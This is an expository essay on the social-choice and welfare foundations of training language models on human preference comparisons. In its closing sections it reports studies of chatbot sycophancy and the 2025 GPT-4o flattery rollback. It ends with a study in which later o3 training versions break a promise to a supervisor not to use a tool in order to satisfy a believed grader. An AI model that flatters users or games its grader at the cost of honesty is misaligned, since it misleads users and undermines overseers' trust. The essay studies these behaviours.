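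Agreement between annotators was the most successful signal, but it is another measure of noise. Four annotators will agree about an obvious spelling mistake as readily as about dangerous advice, and they may spot the spelling mistake faster. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model picks the right response, so a higher score doesn't show that the differences in reward are the right size.

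Kaufmann and colleagues also trained systems on three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, using differences in the true score as the signal. These systems generally did better than those trained with a Bradley-Terry fit, but the experiments were small and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers have not yet tested whether a language model trained on such rewards gives better answers.

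### How many questions would be enough

Asking for the strength of every preference may be unnecessary. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which the organisers know every voter's full ranking and can ask each voter a few questions about how much particular candidates are worth to them. With $m$ candidates, on the order of $(\log m)^2$ questions per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant, however large $m$ is. Zhao and colleagues apply this to training, with prompts as the voters and strategies as the candidates.

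The method uses the ranking to reduce the number of questions. The first question is what the top option is worth. A binary search then finds the last option in the ranking worth at least half as much. Each question in the search is about the middle option of the part of the ranking that could still contain the answer. With 100 options, the search takes about seven questions. The method gives every option above the one it finds the same value as that option. Repeating the search for a quarter, an eighth and further fractions gives a rough value for every option that could matter much.

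For 100 options, $(\log_2 m)^2$ is about 44, and for a million it is about 400, so the saving is large only when there are many options. The theorem also does not specify the constant multiplier. Asking each voter only on the order of $\log m$ questions still reduces the distortion to the order of $\sqrt{m}$. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Amanatidis and colleagues conjectured that about $\log m$ questions would be enough for constant distortion.

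The answers don't have to be exact. If each is within a constant factor of the truth, the guarantee still holds with a worse constant, so moderate exaggeration about money would be tolerable. But the answers have to share a scale across prompts. Amanatidis and colleagues also allow relative questions, such as whether one option is worth at least ten times as much as another, but their guarantee for these assumes that each voter's values add up to 1. In training, this would mean assuming that every prompt matters equally. Asking whether D is ten times as good as E doesn't show whether the medicines matter more than the tablecloth.

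The guarantee also requires questions about every prompt, and a chatbot receives far too many for that. Zhao and colleagues say it remains an open problem to design such questions and calibrate the answers to reflect real utility.

### Comparing inferred and reported strengths

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset can't show whether inferred strengths match reported ones, because each pair in the training data has only one label. An experiment could test this by combining Mosteller and Nogee's repeated choices with Butler and colleagues' reports of strength. The same annotators would compare each of several hundred pairs about twenty times over several weeks, with the order of the answers reversed half the time. On other days, they would report how strong each preference was. Since people may remember their earlier choices, some repetitions would use reworded answers that differ in the same way.

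The pairs of answers should vary separately in how easy it is to see which answer is better and in how much the difference matters. Some pairs would contain an obvious typing mistake, and others a subtle error in a dose. If noise in an annotator's choices measures strength of preference, the reward differences inferred from those choices should be proportional to the strengths the annotator reports, with the same ratio for easy and difficult pairs. If noise mostly measures ease, the inferred strengths will be much larger than the reported ones for the typing mistakes and much smaller for the dose errors.

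A mismatch would not show which measure was wrong, because reported strengths can also reflect confidence or exaggeration. To find out which, the annotators would also choose between small models, such as AE and BD, after seeing all of the models' answers and an explanation of the differences. If the reported strengths predicted these choices and the inferred ones did not, developers would have to collect new data rather than find a better formula for the comparisons they already have.

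## Whether conflicting comparisons can be combined into one objective

Measuring preferences better helps only if there is an ordering to measure, and comparison data may not contain one. A single annotator can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and annotators whose individual preferences are consistent can still disagree with one another.

### Cycles in one person's choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is nicer, the second to the third because of the green ball, and the third to the first because of the blue one. In each comparison, the two boxes' balls of the other colors seem equally attractive to her.

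An annotator could do the same with three responses that differ in accuracy, clarity and tone:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a rater notices a gap of 2 between scores on one quality, but not a gap of 1. She then picks F over G for accuracy, G over H for clarity and H over F for tone, which is a cycle that no utility function can represent.

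The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she will always pay some small amount for the next swap, whatever she has already paid. It also has little force against an annotator, who makes no trades. The practical difficulty for a developer is that a cycle gives no guidance about which response the model should produce.

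The cycle in this example is easy to resolve. If the three qualities matter equally, each response scores 3 in total, so giving them all the same reward would reflect what she values. Her preferences form a cycle only because she overlooks small differences, but other cycles may not have such an explanation.

### Responses that a person cannot rank

Suppose a user writes that her father died this morning and asks what to do. One response consoles her, and the other lists the calls she has to make today. An annotator can't say which is better.

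She may be indifferent, regarding each response as at least as good as the other, or she may find them incomparable, regarding neither as at least as good as the other. A common test is to improve one response slightly, for example by correcting a spelling mistake in the consoling one. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer the corrected response, so if she still can't choose, she was not indifferent.

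The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's ranking. If the person reflected or learned more, some gaps would close in only one way and others could close in several ways. The third kind never closes, because the person can't put the options' advantages on the same footing. The encyclopedia's example is someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Giving annotators more time would help with the first kind but not the third.

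A reward is a single number per response, so one response's reward must be higher than, lower than or equal to another's. Incomparability is a fourth possibility that no pair of numbers can represent. If a developer gives the two responses equal rewards, correcting the spelling mistake in the consoling response breaks the tie. Suppose the correction adds 0.1 to the reward, the starting model was equally likely to give either response, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a strength of 0.02. The trained model would then give the consoling response 99 percent of the time, although the annotator still has no view about which is better.

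Dropping pairs that annotators mark as impossible to compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't avoid this problem, because the reward model still assigns a number to each response and so ranks the pair. If annotators must choose instead, they may pick at random, and the resulting even split looks the same as indifference. A chatbot that could distinguish the two cases could give either response when they tied, but might ask the user which kind of help she wanted when they were incomparable.

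### What a cycle costs a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model converts each win rate into a difference in reward, and around any cycle these differences must cancel:

$$[r(F)-r(G)] + [r(G)-r(H)] + [r(H)-r(F)] = 0.$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of comparisons that no single set of rewards can fit. The first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. Matching each win rate requires a reward difference of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the three differences would add up to 2.08, but differences around a cycle must add up to 0. The best compromise is to give all three responses the same reward, which predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for predicting the true win rates.

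Dong and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on this unavoidable error. If $C$ is the sum around three randomly drawn responses, and $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the three pairs, where $p$ is a pair's win rate, the extra loss is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C^2\big].$$

The bound applies to reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than the data. It depends on the square of $C$, so slight inconsistencies need not have much effect.

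A reward model's rewards depend only on the features of a response that its internal representation includes. If it includes only one feature, and F and H share it, the model must give them the same reward. It then can't learn that H usually beats F, but the comparisons also no longer form a cycle in its representation. Dong and colleagues divide the extra loss into a part from missing features and a part from cycles. They show that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbots, the total extra loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

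This is a weak argument for leaving features out. In the example with three responses, the total error is the same whether the model records one feature or both. More generally, a reward model can learn to ignore a feature, so adding features can't worsen the best achievable fit. Where the measured total error went up, the cause was presumably limited data or how the researchers fitted the rewards.

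### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three annotators notice every difference between F, G and H, but each cares about only one quality. The one who cares about accuracy ranks F first, then H, then G. The one who cares about clarity ranks them G, F, H, and the one who cares about tone ranks them H, G, F. Two of the three prefer F to H, two prefer H to G, and two prefer G to F. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give an ordering even though each annotator has one. Each majority preference has a win rate of two thirds, so fitting a reward model to the pooled choices leads to the same problem as in Dong and colleagues' example.

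Majority preferences among responses can form a cycle even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. This is called the Condorcet paradox. It doesn't always arise. For example, if the responses differed only in length, and each annotator preferred whichever was closer to their ideal length, the majority preferences of an odd number of annotators could not form a cycle.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove the difficulty in general. He considered rules that turn any set of individual orderings of three or more options into one collective ordering. He required that the collective ordering rank X above Y whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of X and Y depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, where one person's preferences always prevail. Majority voting avoids dictatorship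 but can fail to produce an ordering. The Borda count, which adds up pairwise wins, always produces one, but its ranking of X and Y can change with how people rank other options.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Arrow's rules use only orderings, which contain no comparison between people. Suppose the annotator who cares about accuracy is deciding how much medicine to take, and the one who cares about tone is idly curious. These rules can't give the first annotator more weight, because her ordering doesn't show how much is at stake for her.

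Knowing how strong each person's preferences are isn't enough to solve this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have a separate zero and unit for each person, and Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for them. A developer can't add up two people's gains without knowing how their units compare, just as a separate scale for each prompt left the choice between AE and BD open.

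John Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons of different people's well-being from preferences, a proposal Broome (1993) explains in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. People have preferences about their conditions of life, such as where they live and what they consume. They can also imagine having someone else's character, abilities and values. An extended preference ranks combinations of living conditions and personal characteristics, such as living in a small flat as a person who loves solitude against living in a large house as a person who hates it. If everybody had the same extended preferences, these might show whether one person's situation is better for her than another's is for him.

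Harsanyi argued that everyone must rank lives the same way, because preferences have causes. Two people who want different things must differ in upbringing, biology or something else. If we include all those causes in the description of the lives that people rank, he argued, nothing remains that could make their rankings differ.

Broome objects that something that causes a person's preferences still affects those preferences when the person also has preferences about it. He prefers being an academic, with an academic's character and modest conditions, to being a financial adviser with her character and conditions, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value it if he were her, but he still values it now. He would expect her to have the opposite preference.

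He also shows how the mistake can creep in through the mathematics. Suppose someone cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages. At age $t$, her preferences have the utility function

$$\tfrac{t}{100}\log(\text{comfort}) + \big(1-\tfrac{t}{100}\big)\log(\text{excitement}).$$

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, this gives 3.89 at age 50 and 3.93 at age 60. The function divided by $t/100$ represents the same preferences at each age, but it reverses the order, giving 7.78 at 50 and 6.55 at 60. We cannot tell from either pair of numbers which age is better for her, because her preferences at each age concern only comfort and excitement. Comparing two people by putting their different characteristics into one formula has the same flaw.

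Harsanyi also argues that if I had every one of your characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so your life would be exactly as good for me as it is for you. The same holds for anyone else who imagines living your life. Broome accepts this but denies that it makes extended preferences agree. My preferring your life to a third person's can't be what makes yours better. At most, rational and well-informed people might agree about which life is better, and he sees nothing irrational or ill-informed in either his values or the financial adviser's.

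Broome is sure we can compare people's well-being, but he thinks the comparison has to rest on something other than preferences. People's extended preferences may still agree in extreme cases. For example, hardly anyone would rather be the user who takes two dangerous medicines together than the user who gets rambling advice about a tablecloth. Such agreement could guide a developer in obvious cases, though on Broome's view it would only be evidence that one outcome is worse and would not make it worse.

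### What standard training does with disagreement

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one Bradley-Terry model, which combines conflicting preferences even if no one has chosen a rule for combining them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, evenly drawn pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

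Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the fit is as good as possible, slightly changing the reward of a response $y$ no longer reduces the loss, which requires that

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z),$$

where both sums run over all the responses and a response ties with itself. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side rises with $r(y)$ in the same way for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

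Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80 percent of users and 20 to the rest, for an average of 3.2. Mentioning it is better on average, but the response that omits it wins 80 percent of comparisons and gets a fitted reward 1.39 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utilities from such data. Fitting a reward to comparisons ranks responses by average utility in some cases, for instance when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant example is not one of these cases, because people disagree about the grant far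 more than about most advice.

Adding near-copies of a response can also change the result. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer F to G, and a copy of G is added that everybody finds slightly worse than the original. F beats each version of G 60 percent of the time, for a total of 1.2 wins. G beats F 40 percent of the time and always beats its copy, for a total of 1.4, so G now has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody then has to define how similar two responses are.

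The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has more wins. Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, so they may lose this guarantee. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) constructed a case where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Every voter prefers one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round because its weights must also fit many other comparisons. The case proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

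Conflicts can also arise when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, in which the harmful response came from a chatbot that someone had tricked into giving it. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52 percent of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 4 percent, and the one trained on both in 25 percent.

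They then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each response, so disagreement shows up as a wide range. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the figure from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The method can detect disagreement that nobody recorded. But giving priority to the low end means deciding whose objections count most, and it could equally suppress advice that a minority badly needs.

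### A game between two models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reward. They train a model that reads two responses together and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Because it scores pairs instead of single responses, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the language model $\pi$ that does best against its strongest opponent:

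$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two players who each pick a model, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, from which neither player gains by switching. The solution wins at least half the time against every alternative.

For the cycle among F, G and H, the solution is to give each response a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution is to give that response every time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

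Munos and colleagues compare maximising reward with the Nash solution on a population with three types of people. The first type prefers G to F, the second F to H and the third H to G, and each is otherwise indifferent. If 31.3 percent belong to the first type and 34.3 percent to each of the others, F gets a slightly higher reward than G or H, and a model that only maximises reward always answers with F. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the model always answers with G. The Nash solution for the original population answers with F and G 34.3 percent of the time each and with H 31.3 percent of the time, and these shares change only gradually as the population does. In practice the two approaches would differ less, because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect of such a small difference in reward.

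In training, the language model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The predicted chance that people prefer the first response serves as the reward. Munos and colleagues used a blend of the current and starting models as the opponent, and tested the method on summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in a simpler version, where the model plays against itself, and proposed a more stable version.

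Nash learning solves the problem of cycles, but it still does not account for strength of preference. In the Pell Grant example, the response that omits the grant wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the Nash solution always omits the grant.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a trained model can fall short of the best achievable average utility. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

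$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues call it the temperature. It is unrelated to the penalty strength, which is also written $\beta$. If people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

When each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion (the worst-case ratio of best to achieved average utility) of at least

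$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

given enough possible responses. This is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large, and about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6.

The proof uses an example with one special response among ordinary ones. In it, 1 percent of users value the special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 99 percent value the special response at 0 and all others at about 0.0043. The first group's preference is strong, so they nearly always choose the special response. The second group's preference is weak, so they choose against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, and every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average utility of 0.01 and the others about 0.0043, but no one can tell from the comparisons which response is special.

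Nash learning achieves exactly this minimum. The model it produces wins at least half the time against the model with the highest average utility. Over the relevant range, the logistic curve is close enough to a straight line that a model with a much lower average utility couldn't do this. The guarantee also holds when training must stay close to the starting model, however the developer picks the pairs to compare.

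Standard RLHF training does worse, and DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Without a limit on how far training can move the model, the distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ and at most on the order of $\beta^2$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$, and it has no upper bound if developers can choose which responses to pair with each other in any way they like.

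An example of the exponential case has three responses and $\beta = 10$. Nearly all users value $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while two in ten thousand value only $b$, at 1. Most comparisons involve $c$, which beats both of the others almost every time. Because of the few users who value only $b$, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ ends up with a higher reward than $a$. The starting model almost never answers with $c$, and the limit prevents it from learning to, which leaves only $a$ and $b$. Training therefore favours $b$, although $a$ has about 500 times $b$'s average utility.

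For this to happen, $c$ must appear in the training comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, even though the starting model hardly ever produces it. Developers would avoid this mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine the mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, using a version of standard training that clips extreme rewards, and in their subtitle they describe RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is better read as a warning about how developers choose comparisons than as a prediction about ordinary training.

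### Different answers for different groups

All these methods give every user the same mix of responses, but a chatbot often knows something about its user and can adapt its answer. If half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B, no single mix gives an average utility above 0.5. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart achieves 1 by giving each group the response it values.

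Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the developer lists in advance. This is difficult when groups overlap, because a low-income student who is also a parent and a nurse can receive only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require more than a thousand models, most with very little data. Their method instead keeps a mix of responses for each group and combines the mixes for the groups a user belongs to. With enough comparisons, no single mix of responses beats the trained model by more than a small margin within any group. Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound then holds for every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups need many more.

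Dividing people into groups doesn't improve the worst-case bound if group membership doesn't help predict what they want. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the model can be trained to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. For example, if the college chatbot can identify low-income students, it can tell them about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to everyone else.

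Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This is encouraging, but four coffees are far simpler than a chatbot's possible answers, and the simulated choices followed from the ratings. The guarantee also covers only groups that someone has listed.

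### Which results compare people's utilities

Some of these results concern only how often one response beats another. Others involve adding up different people's utilities, which makes sense only if the utilities are on a common scale.

| Result | Assumes utilities are comparable between people? |
|---|---|
| Reward differences around a cycle sum to zero | No |
| Arrow's theorem | No; it uses only orderings |
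| Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count | No |
| The Borda ranking can differ from average utility | Yes |
| The Nash solution wins at least half the time against any alternative | No |
| Gölz and colleagues' distortion bounds | Yes |
| Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee about comparisons within groups | No |
| Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee about average utility within groups | Yes |

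Gölz and colleagues assume in two ways that utilities can be compared across users. They average utilities on one scale from 0 to 1, so 0.5 counts as the same amount for every user. They also give every user the same $\beta$, so when the gap in utility between two options is the same, every user is equally likely to choose the one with higher utility.

More data from each person would reduce the loss but would not remove these assumptions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of preference in the population and how common each is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how often each user must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank models by average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates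 average utility from how long people take to choose. It assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which in effect means a common $\beta$.

If $\beta$ varies between people, a developer who assumes it is the same for everyone will give careful annotators more weight than hurried ones who care just as much. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this mistake.

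## Whether the objections from welfare economics apply to training on feedback

Even if a developer could measure everyone's preferences accurately and combine them fairly, critics of welfare economics would still ask whether a model that satisfies those preferences does people any good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces current training methods to the theory that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and lists misinformed and adapted preferences among the theory's weaknesses. But those weaknesses apply to training only if feedback expresses the kind of preference the theory is about, and much feedback does not.

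### Annotators and users

Two people might prefer response D, which warns against combining two medicines, to response E, which misses the danger. One is a paid annotator who follows guidelines to compare answers to a stranger's question. She takes neither medicine and earns the same fee whichever response she picks. Her choice records a judgment about quality. The other is the user who asked the question. When he presses the thumbs-up button, he reports that he is pleased with something he got for himself, as a shopper does by buying the same bread again.

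*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles annotators may have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a response is true, or about what their community thinks, such as whether most people would find a response offensive. Or they may exercise authority, as a representative sample of the public that the developer has agreed to follow. An annotator's choice is not a sign of what is good for the annotator in any of these roles.

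Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind, although it affects whom they should hire and how they should check the work. A developer who wants evidence on questions about medicines should look for pharmacists, and can be somewhat reassured if they agree. A developer who wants the public to decide what a chatbot may joke about needs a random sample, and should expect its members to disagree. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and designing a procedure for each.

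### The objections one by one

| Objection | Annotators judging responses for other people | Users rating responses to their own requests |
|---|---|---|
| The preference rests on a false belief | Applies | Applies |
| The preference depends on the wording | Applies | Applies |
| The person has adapted to bad conditions | Rarely applies | Applies |
| The person acts from commitment | Not in its original form | Not in its original form |

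False beliefs can distort annotators' and users' choices equally. An annotator who has never heard of the drug interaction may pick E because it is friendlier, and so may a user. The developer can give annotators a reference book or hire experts, but can do little about what users know when they give feedback. Wording can also sway both groups. Coyne cites research showing that very small changes to a question can substantially change people's answers. For example, people might call a response offensive and still not want the system to be incapable of producing it.

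Adaptation is mainly a problem with users' feedback. If the labourer who has stopped wanting land asks a chatbot how to manage on his wages, he may give a thumbs-up to a plan that never mentions land. Training on such ratings would teach the model to leave land out. An annotator rating the same plan hasn't been through what he has. She might think labourers shouldn't hope for much, but that would be a prejudice about his life rather than an adaptation to her own. Annotators can adapt in a smaller way, by reading so many chatbot responses that they stop noticing the usual faults.

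When people act from commitment, like the woman who knowingly drinks arsenic, their choices don't show what is good for them. This isn't a problem for annotation, because annotators' choices aren't linked to their own well-being in the first place. An annotator who finds safety warnings tedious but picks the response with the warning because the guidelines call for it is acting from commitment, and this makes her data better.

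Users' preferences are linked to their own welfare, but a break in that link does less harm here than in economics. If someone asks a chatbot for help with an application to donate a kidney and rates the help highly, her rating shows that the chatbot helped with what she was trying to do, but not that donating is good for her. The developer needs further evidence only if it also wants to claim that the model makes its users better off.

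In Sen's examples, people take others into account at their own expense. Users raise a different worry, because they may not take others into account when they rate a response. For example, if a chatbot helps someone write a cruel message to his sister, only he can rate the help.

Preferences might still be good evidence of well-being, but on the evidential view this requires that people have true beliefs about the options, can judge what is good for them, and aim to promote it. Annotators don't meet the last condition, since they aren't choosing for themselves. One could instead require them to aim at the user's good, but they know almost nothing about the user, and their guidelines may also include other criteria, such as truthfulness.

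Users probably meet all three conditions when they rate the length, tone or layout of an answer. But people often ask for advice because they can't judge a matter themselves, and when they rate the answer they don't yet know how the advice will turn out. Their ratings are therefore least reliable in some of the conversations that matter most to their well-being.

### Replies that take the user's side

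The most detailed evidence that people prefer responses that may be bad for them concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the actions in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other potential harms.

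These rates count only responses that took an explicit position, which a typical model did for 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint with the same title that other ways of counting give the same pattern.

The Reddit result from Cheng and colleagues does not by itself establish that models are biased towards the poster. The study used 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had condemned the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. But according to the preprint, the models could reply only with one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. One would also need to know how often the models condemn people whom the forum had cleared.

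Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

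| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After a critical reply, 75 percent of the messages included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent after a supportive reply.

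People therefore gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologise. Critics of training on preferences would have predicted this result, but it doesn't show that the supportive reply was worse for the people who liked it. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure well-being or follow participants over time, and the "dependence" in their title refers to how likely people said they were to come back. They also compared approving replies with outright disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from the harshness of the disapproving replies. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

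Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. An annotator compares two, and might recognize the flattery when the critical reply is next to it.

### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which a representative sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. In a follow-up two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. Among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

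Discussing a personal matter didn't make people measurably better off than the control group, who talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, with a range of uncertainty from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

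The trial varied what people talked about and filtered out harmful messages. It shows that people will act on a popular chatbot's advice without benefiting more than they would from a chat about hobbies. Because everyone used the same model, the trial doesn't show whether one with a different training objective would have done them more good.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses.

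Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with them. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

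The episode fits the distinction between annotators and users, since users' ratings probably pulled the model towards flattery while the main reward pulled against it. It is weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that people generally prefer flattery. Early testers approved of the update, but, as Cheng and colleagues mention, it met with a public backlash. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, also pointed out that one default personality can't suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users.

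### Poor data, short horizons and wrong objectives

Suppose a man prefers a reply that takes his side in a quarrel, and things go badly for him. If he would have preferred the critical reply after seeing both and learning what the flattering one left out, the developer had poor data. If he regrets his choice a month later, the developer asked him too soon. Preferences themselves are the wrong objective only if he would still choose the flattering reply after learning the facts and having time to reflect, but that reply is worse for him or for other people.

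None of these studies tests that last possibility. Cheng and colleagues recorded immediate reactions from people who had seen one reply. OpenAI relied on a small early test. Luettgau and colleagues waited before measuring, but they compared topics of conversation. All three results are compatible with the view that preferences are a good objective that developers measure badly or too early.

Training can also go wrong when the objective is right. A model rewarded for good work may learn to do good work, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that wanted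 one thing and company leaders who wanted the opposite, and the other set swapped the two. If each copy follows what it believes the grader wants, the model is seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards or on what it believes the leadership wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

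In a wider set of 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences in programming style more closely. In conflicts between users, company leaders and the law that involved no grader, their behaviour changed much less. The trend was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

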